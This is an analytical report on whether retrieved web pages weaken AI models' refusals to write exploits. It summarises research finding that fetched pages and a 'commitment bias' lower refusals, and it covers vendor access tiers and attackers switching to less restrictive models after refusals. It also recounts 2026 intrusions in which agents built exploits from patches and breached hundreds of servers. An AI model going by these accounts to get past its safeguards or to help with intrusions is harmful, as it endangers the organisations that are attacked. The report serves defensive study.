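Anthropic turned off Claude's safeguards when it tested the model on security patches, but commercial models usually decline when a customer asks for attack code. An agent with a search tool might read a page containing that code before it answers, which could change its answer.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a model that refuses to write an exploit from memory may summarise, quote or adapt one once the text is in its context. Adapting is the most serious because an adapted exploit may work on a target where the published code failed. A summary of an advisory gives users little that they could not have read themselves, and they could have downloaded a quoted exploit.

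Retrieval can also help an attacker without changing what the model refuses, because a retrieved advisory gives the model more information about the flaw. To separate the two effects, let r be the share of requests the model agrees to, and w the share of those that produce a working exploit. The overall success rate is r × w.

Suppose that a closed-book model agrees to 10% of requests and 20% of its exploits work, so 2% of requests succeed. With a published exploit in its context, it agrees to 20% of requests and 80% of its exploits work, so 16% succeed. Success rises eightfold because the model is twice as willing and, with better information, its exploits are four times as likely to work. The hypothesis is about willingness (r), while experiments with safeguards switched off mostly measure how often exploits work (w).

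One reason to expect r to rise is that the text is already public, so repeating it may seem to do little harm. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to bypass its safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would get a high rating, but one that did so today would get the lowest because every scanner already detects the flaw.

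Retrieved text may also make the request resemble routine work that is usually harmless, such as summarising a document or adjusting sample code. A model that has started to fetch and use a page may tend to complete the task. A document about an attack may also steer the answer towards that subject and bring out related knowledge from the model's training.

Retrieved text may also make a model more likely to refuse. A vague question about a piece of software might seem innocent until the model reads that the flaw lets strangers take over a server. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) cites earlier research that found retrieved text can make models refuse too much. A provider can also run filters over the pages an agent fetches and the answers it gives, and a page of attack code gives those filters more to detect.

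### The same requests with and without a web page

Nawal and colleagues came closest to testing the hypothesis, using a framework they call AgentREVEAL. They took 320 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and gathered 1,405 real, unaltered web pages on the same subjects. A language model rated each page from 1 (argues against the harmful act) to 5 (directly helps with it).

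The tests covered eight open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Granite, Llama and Phi families, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. All are small and, as of late 2026, old. Every model received the same standard safety instructions.

The researchers supplied the pages, so the models did not search for them. In the main condition, the model received a page's address along with the harmful request and used a tool to fetch the page before answering. In another, the prompt contained the page's text. In a third, the model fetched the page in one turn and received the harmful request only in the next. The researchers used saved copies, so the text was the same each time.

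GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Its scores agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators.

| What the model received | Average score, eight models |
|---|---|
| Request only | 1.80 |
| Request, then a fetched page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| Relevant page fetched in an earlier turn, then the request | 2.44 |
| Request with the relevant page's text in the prompt | 2.47 |
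| Request, then a fetched relevant page | 2.66 |

The rate of harmful compliance, counted as a score of 3 or more, rose from 28.7% with the request alone to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page. Unrelated pages made almost no difference, so tool use alone does not explain the rise. But the average score was higher when the model fetched the relevant page than when the same text was in its prompt, so fetching did have some effect.

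Seven of the eight models complied more when they fetched the page after seeing the harmful request than when they fetched it beforehand. Nawal and colleagues call this a commitment bias, meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it.

Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score to 2.25, while pages that directly helped with the act raised the score to 2.91. This suggests that a page's content matters as well as its subject, although pages with different ratings may have differed in other ways, such as length.

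### The results for cybercrime

Fifty-two of the requests concerned cybercrime, and their scores rose more than those of any other category when the models were given a fetched page. They averaged 3.39 with the page, 1.50 points higher than without it. With the page, scores ranged from 1.99 for Phi-4-mini to 4.32 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, still scored 3.69.

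The researchers also tested six larger commercial models: GPT-4, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. These tests used only pages that argued against the harmful act. Cybercrime was the only category in which all six scores rose, by amounts ranging from 0.10 points for o4-mini to 0.94 for DeepSeek-V3. Claude's score rose by 0.24 and GPT-4's by 0.33. Overall, excluding copyright, the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude rose by less than 0.1.

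The effect was much smaller in models that already refused nearly everything. It might have been larger if the pages had contained attack code, but Nawal and colleagues do not report that test for the commercial models.

These figures are only a rough guide to how models handle exploit requests, because the cybercrime category is broader than attacks on known vulnerabilities and the study does not give separate results for exploits. GPT-4o judged whether an answer was harmful, and nobody ran the code, so an answer could score 5 even if its exploit did not work.

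The researchers collected five pages about Dirty COW, a Linux flaw with a 2016 CVE number. The pages ranged from a company's patching notice to a tutorial on exploiting the kernel. The researchers used them as the unrelated material for other requests. They do not report how the models handled requests about Dirty COW itself, which would have been a more relevant test.

### Where the harmful details came from

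Nawal and colleagues tested whether models copy or adapt what they read, as the hypothesis implies they would. They looked at cases where a page arguing against the harmful act had made the answers of two Qwen models worse. Roughly 90% of the three-word sequences in those answers did not appear on the page, and the wording was mostly closer to what the model could produce from its own knowledge.

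The page seems to have weakened the refusal, and the model then supplied the details itself. For the smaller of the two models, the probability that an answer began like a refusal fell from 83% to 18% when the page was in context. It rose back to 65% when the researchers replaced the page's key terms with neutral words but kept its warnings.

A retrieved page cannot prompt a model to recall an exploit for a flaw disclosed after its training, as React2Shell was for many models. The model would have to copy the attack from the page or work it out from the details there. The close analysis covered only pages that opposed the harmful act, so it does not show how readily a model would copy or adapt a published exploit.

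It also means that a warning notice with no attack code might weaken refusals about an old, famous flaw. Whether that happens with current commercial models is unknown.

### How well filters worked

The researchers tested one filter, Llama Guard 3, in several positions. It worked best on finished answers, where it cut the rate of harmful compliance when the model had a fetched page from 46.4% to 5.1%. This closed most of the gap with answers written without a page, for which the corresponding rate was 3.6%. However, the filter's false-positive rate was between 21% and 25% for answers written with a page, compared with 7% to 9% for those written without one.

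The same filter was much less useful for checking web pages, flagging only 39.4% of those that directly helped with a harmful act. It caught 97.1% of the requests when it was given them alone, but only 86.1% of the harmful pairs when it was given the request and the page together. The filter is a small, general-purpose model, and a company's own cybersecurity filters may do better.

A model may also refuse before it reads anything, so it never sees a page that might have changed its answer. In a separate test, the researchers gave models 296 of the harmful requests and let them decide whether to use the web. Qwen2.5-3B tried to fetch a page for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7%, and o4-mini for 1.4%.

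### Other evidence, and the missing test

Two earlier studies also found that access to outside text made models less safe. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, a small Llama model refused 82% without retrieval, 65% with Wikipedia, and 61% or 62% with the web, depending on the agent software. GPT-4o-mini refused 75% without retrieval and 57% or 63% with the web.

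Text retrieved from Wikipedia lowered the Llama model's refusals almost as much as text from the open web did, so the effect does not seem to require pages full of harmful instructions. Yu and colleagues conclude that safety reminders in the prompt did not solve the problem, but for the Llama model, reminders restored the refusal rate on these requests to 79% or 82%, about where it had started. The reminders worked less well for some of the other models.

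*SafeSearch* (2025) reports that search agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as the models they were built on. It also proposes a training method that rewards an agent for safe searches and answers as well as useful ones. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem through training, since most safety training has focused on models that answer without outside text.

A direct test would give a current commercial model the same exploit requests with and without search, keep its normal safeguards on, and record refusals separately from working exploits. Neither Nawal and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues ran such a test, and the requests Yu and colleagues used concerned bias and general harm. There is therefore only indirect evidence that search gets a model to provide an exploit it would otherwise refuse. There is fairly good evidence that relevant text weakens refusals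 in small, older models, but little evidence for the models most people use now.

### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks for a proof of concept for React2Shell and points the model to the public CVE record and React's advisory. Even though these sources are public, GPT-5.5 declines by default and offers defensive help instead, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, it builds a vulnerable practice server and an exploit that works on it.

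OpenAI published this example in May 2026, when exploits for React2Shell had been public for about five months. Neither the flaw's age nor the links to official documents got the model to provide the exploit. The example shows how OpenAI wants the model to behave, but not how often it does so or whether it opened the links in this case.

Verified defenders still faced limits. In the same example, GPT-5.5 refused to run the exploit against a live outside system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialised work, prepared that attack and tested it on a local practice server.

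OpenAI later reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, including some to build exploit chains. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

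Blue access removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate barely changed, so the model's own training was enough to produce almost all the refusals on these requests. Text in the context might weaken such refusals, since they depend on how the model interprets the situation. OpenAI does not report the same test with retrieved exploits in context.

OpenAI's safeguards have since become stricter for its most capable models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. Additional automated classifiers label the model's reasoning and actions as safe or suspicious, and can stop an agent that appears to be exceeding its permission. These checks could catch an agent that had agreed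 to a harmful task after reading a web page, although OpenAI designed them mainly for agents that misbehave on their own.

The version of Astra released to the public in September could review code and repair flaws but would refuse to create proofs of concept, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards even for Blue users. Only organisations with Red access can switch on an option that reduces refusals. OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals in August, but individuals can now apply only for Blue.

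### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Questions about historical vulnerabilities and requests to fix a known flaw are benign. Developing an exploit is "high-risk dual use", meaning that security professionals do it legitimately but attackers could cause serious harm with it. Anthropic blocks this category for ordinary users.

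Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or patches. Public information is a reason for caution here, whereas Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks treats a violation as less serious if the information is already public. The two positions are compatible because repeating a published description may be harmless, while a working exploit based on it gives the attacker something new.

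Under these rules, an agent may explain a known flaw but may not turn the explanation into an attack. Quoting or annotating a published exploit falls between the two, and the rules do not clearly allow or prohibit it.

Anthropic's classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models. If the classifiers also read retrieved pages, a page of exploit code could easily trigger a block, even when a defender only wants to understand the code. This would be the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

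Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions. The program now has three tiers, which apply to recent models including Claude Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. All users can use the generally available models to review code, patch known issues and look for flaws in their own source code, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt work such as checking whether an exploit succeeds.

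| Developer | Ordinary users | Verified defenders | More advanced access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Code review and patching | Blue: sorting and assessing flaws, malware analysis, checking patches | Red: authorised security testing and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic | Code review, patching, finding flaws in one's own code | Defense Access: sorting and validating flaws, malware analysis | Red Team Access: authorised attacks and exploit development; Specialized Access: testing critical infrastructure |

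### Sending a request to a weaker model

Some blocked requests are answered by a replacement model instead of being refused. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8 answer certain requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a later description of its biology safeguards, Anthropic names Opus 5 as the replacement.

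This arrangement limits what a user can get from the strongest model while still giving them an answer. It makes the most sense for tasks that only the strongest model can do, such as finding a subtle new flaw. It may protect less against attacks on known vulnerabilities, because a published exploit can supply the kind of steps that Opus 4.8 missed in Anthropic's tests on patches.

The weaker model has its own safeguards, so it may well refuse to write the exploit. But for a known vulnerability with public attack code, protection depends much more on that refusal than on the model being less capable.

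### Models that rarely refuse

Whether retrieved text changes refusals matters less for a model that would write the exploit anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the same benchmark on it. The US government's CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits as an agent.

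Its successor, GLM 5.3, appears similar. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, but Epoch AI's experience with the model is consistent with these results.

When Epoch used GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox, Ament and colleagues met with no refusals and triggered no safeguards from any provider, including Z.ai. They had framed the task as a security exercise, but their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from those of a real attacker. This is good evidence that the model would help with such an attack. Epoch did not report how often GLM 5.3 refused without the public fixes, so the result doesn't show whether the fixes made it more willing.

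Z.ai can add filters to its own online service, but people who run the model themselves can avoid those filters and remove the model's other safeguards. An attacker refused by one company's model may therefore just switch to another, as Madhavapeddy's search for the OCaml flaw suggests.

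## Two intrusions in 2026 in which agents fetched public material

In 2026, security companies documented two attackers who had settled on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run their agents. Both attackers accidentally left their own files open to the internet. The files show which public material the agents fetched and how they used it, details that victims can rarely determine themselves. In May, one attacker's agent downloaded published exploit code, tried it on a series of targets and failed. On 31 August, the other attacker's agents compared two versions of the program PaperCut and built an exploit. Over the next two days, the attacker broke into hundreds of servers.

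### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut NG and MF are print management programs that schools, companies and other organisations run on their own servers. On Windows, the software has the highest level of access by default, and it usually connects to the system that manages the organisation's user accounts. An attacker who takes over a PaperCut server is therefore well placed to reach the rest of the network.

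PaperCut published an advisory on 27 August 2026 for two flaws, CVE-2026-81578 and CVE-2026-82078. According to Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the first let an attacker change the program's configuration without logging in, and the second let an attacker run code through an unsafe database connection. An attacker who combined them could take over the server from a web request.

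Other attackers had already exploited the flaws without needing the advisory or the patch. SC Media reports that the flaws were already under attack when PaperCut issued emergency patches that day, and *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) also describes their use as zero-days in late August.

The campaign that used agents began four days later. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through a network of internet sensors, had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since early July because of attacks on several other companies' products. It says the attacker probably speaks Russian. Its timeline of the PaperCut work is unusually exact.

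| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:45 | Creation of the workspace; download of the advisory and of the software from before and after the patch; search for public proofs of concept and exploits |
| 15:18 | First list of possible targets |
| 15:55 | Comparison of the two versions; development of exploits |
| 16:35 | Construction of a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
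| 18:40 | First code execution on a real victim, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Administrator control of that victim's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Start of the mass campaign |

The attacker was developing exploits about 70 minutes after creating the workspace and compromised the first victim just under four hours after creating it. The attacker worked fast but had started late. Riley reports that security researchers and the company Huntress used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure.

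### Where the exploit came from

The exploit most likely came from comparing the patched and unpatched versions of the software. GreyNoise's timeline records the search for public exploits but lists none that the agents found. Blackpoint Cyber, which found the attacker's files while investigating a break-in at a PaperCut server, describes the same step as a search for existing public research. The agents then unpacked both versions, documented the relevant changes and reproduced the suspected attack on the practice network. They would have had much less reason to do this if they had already found a finished exploit.

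The search may still have helped. Working exploits existed by then, although Riley does not say whether their makers published them. The agents could also have learned from a technical write-up without code which part of the program to examine. Blackpoint found an archive of an earlier version of the project, with its own proofs of concept. However, the earliest activity Blackpoint recovered dates from 31 August, so there is no sign that the attacker had been working on these flaws before the advisory.

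The project later added published exploit code, the PaperCut module from the open-source testing framework Metasploit, because the attacker's own method proved unreliable on some servers. The module worked on single targets but failed when the attacker ran it against many at once, because every copy tried to use the same network port. After the agents fixed this, the module completed another break-in.

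These flaws were probably easier to exploit than the ones in Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows, because an attacker could exploit them by changing a setting and misusing a database connection, without corrupting memory. PaperCut is also written in Java, and compiled Java programs are easier to turn back into readable code than most.

PaperCut had disclosed the flaws only days before, so no model could have learned about them in training. Everything the agents knew about them came from the documents, the software or their own trials. Fetching the material saved the attacker little time, because a person could have downloaded the advisory and the two versions in a few minutes. The agents saved more time by comparing the versions and making the result work on hundreds of different servers.

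### What the human did

The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but GreyNoise found that they used a DeepSeek model, so the refusals trained into OpenAI's models did not apply. Blackpoint Cyber could not identify the model behind every change to the code.

A person was directing the work. In their progress notes, the agents referred to a tool "requested by user" and a scan "interrupted by user". At 16:04 on the first day, a little over an hour after the start, the software paused and prompted the attacker for permission to continue. The attacker also had an account with a commercial service that catalogues machines on the internet, and a list from previous campaigns of countries to avoid. GreyNoise's timeline has no entries between 21:00 on 31 August and 07:00 the next morning, which is consistent with a person sleeping, though the timeline may leave out minor events.

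Blackpoint concludes that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Nothing in the files shows a model choosing hundreds of targets and breaking into them by itself. The agents mostly did the engineering around the exploit. They wrote and tested the scanning tools, sorted the failures by cause, then changed the code and recorded what to try next so that a later session could continue from there.

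Once the mass campaign began, it broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise describes hundreds of AI agents, but according to Blackpoint, the program that ran the attacks in parallel, the filters and the retry scripts were all ordinary automation. Criminals have been able to attack many servers at once for decades. An agent that has to read and think about each victim could hardly work that fast, so the speed probably reflects the scripts more than the model that helped write them.

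### How far the attackers got

GreyNoise counted at least 440 breached PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of them, probably because so many schools and universities use PaperCut. GreyNoise could not identify some other victims.

Many of the break-ins went no further than the first server. The attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 systems and deeper Windows secrets from 147, but gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organisations. At one of these, an American high school, that took seven minutes from the first access. In some cases the attacker relied on two Windows flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 that the victim had never patched, so part of the public material used in this campaign was five years old.

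The number is low partly because the attacker did not follow up every break-in immediately. GreyNoise does not know whether the attacker aimed to sell the access, steal data or install ransomware.

The exploit also failed often. Blackpoint Cyber recovered a log from 1 September that lists 291 unsuccessful targets by cause. In 161 cases the attack reached its last step but the expected result never appeared. Another 56 servers did not accept the configuration change. In 60 cases the attacker could run code but could not create an administrator account, for example because permission was denied, the account server was unreachable or, in seven cases, the machine did not run Windows. Twelve more timed out, and the remaining two had other problems.

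The agents learned of these differences from failed attacks on real machines. A practice server would have revealed few of them, and no advisory could have listed them. A fix for servers that accepted only encrypted connections allowed the agents to complete eight more break-ins. The agents also noticed that one of their checks for success was wrong, because it matched a phrase in their own instructions before any connection had opened. But repeated attempts did not solve every problem. On 3 September, after the attacker had removed completed systems and some less useful ones, 398 systems remained on the list, and attacks on 367 of them had failed or were incomplete.

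Ordinary defences also worked in some cases. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a server, stopped at least one attack. Such a firewall can block requests that look suspicious enough, even if the firewall's makers have never seen the exploit.

The attacker had less control over the agents than intended. The list of places to avoid had 28 entries, but GreyNoise's victim table includes 20 servers in eight of those places, including nine servers in South Africa. GreyNoise does not know why. Blackpoint found that the list changed during the campaign and that the attacker later told the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists, which suggests the attacker had noticed the problem.

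### An agent that downloaded published exploits

The other attacker relied more directly on published code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the record of a 7 May 2026 session in which an agent looked for exploits on GitHub and tried to use them. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source framework.

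Unit 42 found no instructions to the agent after the initial task. The agent began with a critical flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public proof of concept and used a search engine for internet-connected machines to find 84 Langflow servers. One ran a vulnerable version, but the exploit failed because it works only if the server logs visitors in automatically or has a public workflow, and this server met neither condition. The agent decided that few of the others were likely to be exploitable and moved on.

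The agent then looked for a better flaw. It checked how many servers ran products from ten families and sorted GitHub repositories of 2026 exploits by stars. It chose a flaw in n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0, and its exploit repository had 258 stars, which the agent took as a sign that attackers were using the exploit widely.

n8n looked like a promising target because the search engine listed 647,017 n8n servers worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 Chinese addresses, contacted roughly 40, and found three servers running vulnerable versions. It reread the exploit code only after finding them, and noticed that the attack needs a web form that accepts file uploads from people who have not logged in. One of the three servers had forms, but all of them required a login. The record ends after the agent scanned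 more than 50 further targets and found no suitable form.

The agent found published exploits, worked out which versions they affected and located servers running those versions, but it did not break into any of them. The exploit code may have been sound, but it depended on conditions that these servers did not meet. The agent could not tell from stars or severity scores how common those conditions were.

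Unit 42 says the attack narrowly failed, since servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. They would have been, but the agent had not found any, and its sample was too small to show how common they are. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. This seems exaggerated, because a short script could check the version numbers of 40 servers. More impressively, the agent gave up on one flaw, compared alternatives and chose another without being told to.

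### The attacker's manual successes

The same attacker had more success with manual attacks. Unit 42 confirmed that in these the attacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product for managing network traffic, and ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a programming notebook. Other manual attacks, on Apache Tomcat web servers and on Windows machines used for remote access, have no confirmed result.

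Across both kinds of attack, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets. The headline of Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) attributes all of them to the agent. Unit 42 does not, and none of the confirmed break-ins came from the autonomous session. Hyrax dates Unit 42's publication to 30 July.

The second half of that headline is also doubtful. Unit 42 found that the attacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only to test connections and settings, so there is no record of Claude refusing an attack. OpenAI, however, confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes the attacker used. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek.

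The attacks described as "manual" may also have involved some AI. The attacker had given Codex access to the folders for developing exploits, including those for some successful attacks, but no conversations survive to show whether it did any work there. Public exploit code probably played a part too, because Unit 42 believes the attacker downloaded it either by hand or through the agent. At least one downloaded exploit, supposedly for a Palo Alto Networks product, was worthless because it contained only placeholder values, like the supposed Redis exploit on GitHub. The attacker seems never to have run it.

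The attacker also automated the reading of advisories with a tool called 1DayNews, which gathered notices of serious flaws from 17 sources, used a DeepSeek model to pick out the ones that looked exploitable, and sent alerts over Telegram. This filter may be more useful than a search tool to someone who exploits known vulnerabilities, because there are around 10,000 disclosures a month and the hard part is deciding which ones to work on.

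When asked to share some files, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which put the exploits, target lists and session records on the open internet.

### Why one campaign worked and the other did not

The two cases do not show that exploits built from patches work better than published ones, because the campaigns differed in too many other ways. The choice of flaw mattered most. The PaperCut flaws needed no login and worked on hundreds of real installations, while the Langflow and n8n exploits needed settings that none of the servers the agent examined had. Comparing versions of n8n would not have changed that, and a published PaperCut exploit would probably have worked on many of the same victims.

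The agents also had different chances to learn. In the PaperCut campaign, they had a practice network, several days, and a person who redirected them. The agent Unit 42 described used downloaded code on strangers' servers without practicing first. Such chances mattered in the CVE-GENIE experiments, where agents reproduced far fewer flaws when they could not correct their mistakes. The models may also have differed, since the campaigns were nearly four months apart.

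The agent in the May session relied more on search, using it to find the exploit, choose the product and get the addresses of possible victims. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker had presumably chosen the flaw already, and the agents fetched raw material for their own analysis. The May agent was also more exposed to the weaknesses of relying on search, such as treating popularity as evidence that an exploit would be useful.

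Both attackers already had experience. One had run earlier campaigns against other products, and the other was a self-described security researcher who broke into servers without the agent. Neither case shows what a beginner could do with the same tools.

### Google's report of an autonomous framework

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly review of how attackers use AI, described an attacker who had tried to run this process without a human. The September edition had found no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. The November edition reports one, called exploit_agent, which Google found on another server that its owner had left exposed.

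*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the exploit_agent framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. It was connected to several leading commercial models and to others that the attacker ran locally. Such a framework can switch to a local model when a commercial one refuses, but Google's findings do not show whether exploit_agent did so.

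The server also held data stolen from victims, which appear to have been mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education. The attacker was therefore probably breaking into real sites, but the data may not have come from exploit_agent. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords, installing hidden access tools and removing those of rival attackers. A comment in Russian in the settings described the framework as a "pilot".

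Neither Markovic nor Riley says how many exploits worked or names a flaw that the framework exploited, so Google's evidence is good on how the framework operates but weak on how well it works. The results of the PaperCut attack are clear, but a person was involved throughout. If exploit_agent works reliably, defenders would no longer have the four days that PaperCut's customers had between the advisory and the start of that attacker's work, because a system that watches for patches can start within minutes.

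More attackers are taking up simpler tools. Markovic reports that criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups have used open-source frameworks that defenders built to test their own networks. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors. The tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when one fails. Google says the traffic and code they leave behind make them easier to detect.

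Google also sees many AI-written exploits that do not work, like those that appeared after React2Shell was disclosed. As more attackers generate exploits, an agent that searches for published ones will have to sort through more broken ones.

### Whether the exploitation figures show an effect

If agents have made it much easier to exploit known vulnerabilities, attackers should be exploiting more of them. The most relevant figures are in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which, according to Greig, counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the monthly averages, from which the number of known vulnerabilities can be calculated by subtraction.

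| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known vulnerabilities | About 2.5 | About 7 |

Known vulnerabilities account for about 60% of the increase, and attackers exploited nearly three times as many of them per month as in 2025. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22. The other seven months averaged between nine and ten, slightly above the 2025 level.

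AI could produce this pattern by helping attackers build exploits from patches, advisories and published code, though Google offers this only as a possible explanation. The simplest alternative is that attackers had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures doubled between January and August. AI may have contributed to that rise by finding flaws, but this is a different effect from an agent turning an advisory into an attack. The numbers are also small enough that a handful of skilled groups working harder, with or without AI, could account for an increase of four or five flaws a month.

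The totals depend heavily on what each organisation counts. VulnCheck found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, more than three times Google's total for eight months. Google counted only flaws that were both made public and attacked within the period, while VulnCheck's figure can include older flaws that attackers had only just begun to use. Agents could well make old flaws more attractive, since the public record about them is complete, but a rise in attacks on those flaws would not appear in Google's count.

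Google's main example is similarly ambiguous. An AI agent from the company Hacktron discovered the BeyondTrust flaw that several groups soon exploited. This shows that AI can help researchers find flaws, but it is not evidence that the attackers used AI to build their exploits.

Attackers had also become much faster before agents could help them. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects estimates by Google's Mandiant of the typical time between a patch and the first attack. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023, all before Fang and colleagues published their GPT-4 study in April 2024. It then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, meaning that attacks on the typical exploited flaw began before it had a patch.

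A negative time to exploitation mostly reflects zero-days, so it is a poor guide to what happens after a patch. For example, the PaperCut flaws count as zero-days and have a negative time to exploitation because other attackers were using them before 27 August. Yet the campaign that breached 440 servers began after the patch and used public material. That campaign does not increase the number of exploited known vulnerabilities in statistics of this kind.

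Counting exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims. A flaw adds one to the total whether a spy agency uses it once or an attacker uses it on hundreds of schools. If agents mainly help attackers by keeping a campaign going across many different servers, as Blackpoint Cyber argues, attackers could do far more damage without exploiting more flaws.

VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI. That figure depends on who found the flaw, not on how attackers built the exploit, so it would exclude a flaw that a person discovered and an agent exploited from the patch. It is also close to VulnCheck's ratio for all flaws in the first half of the year, 1.4%, so AI-discovered flaws do not seem to be unusually safe. Google adds that public data undercount the flaws that AI discovers, which makes any such percentage uncertain.

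To see the effect of agents, researchers would need to count victims after each patch and find out how the attackers got their exploits. GreyNoise and Blackpoint could do this for PaperCut largely because the attacker had left a folder open.

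## What AI adds for people who already have the internet

Attackers found exploits with search engines long before they had AI agents. To measure what AI adds, researchers need to compare people who have AI with people who can already search the web. Otherwise, they may credit the AI with help that a search engine would have given.

It is rarely possible to tell from real attacks how much AI helped, because nobody knows what the same attacker would have managed without it. A randomised trial can measure this by assigning people at random to work with or without AI. A large enough difference between the groups is then probably due to the AI.

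### Two differences that need separate experiments

For a given kind of person, a given task and a fixed time limit, with P standing for probability:

uplift = P(success with AI and search) − P(success with search alone)

The value of search to someone who already has AI is a different quantity:

retrieval's contribution = P(success with AI and search) − P(success with AI alone)

Here "AI alone" means a person using a model that cannot look anything up. Rohlf's critique of the 2024 GPT-4 study was about retrieval, which Rohlf suspected contributed a lot to the results.

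Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices can build a working exploit in a day with search alone, 20% with AI alone and 45% with both. The uplift from adding AI to search is then 45 − 10 = 35 percentage points, and the gain from adding search to AI is 45 − 20 = 25 points.

Adding uplift and retrieval's contribution gives 60 points, more than the 45% who succeeded. To see why, suppose also that nobody succeeds without search or AI. Search alone then accounts for 10 points and AI alone for 20. The other 15 appear only when people have both, perhaps because they find an exploit that the AI did not know about and that they could not have repaired without AI. Uplift (20 + 15) and retrieval's contribution (10 + 15) both include those 15 points, so the sum counts them twice.

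The sum can also be too low, as the last row of this table shows. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Search alone | AI alone | Both | Uplift | Retrieval's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and search help each other | 10% | 20% | 45% | 35 points | 25 points |
| The model already knows most of the material | 10% | 40% | 45% | 35 points | 5 points |
| AI and search provide much the same help | 40% | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 5 points |

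In the second case, removing the search tool would barely reduce the danger. In the third, the AI does the task well but adds little, because people could already do it with a search engine.

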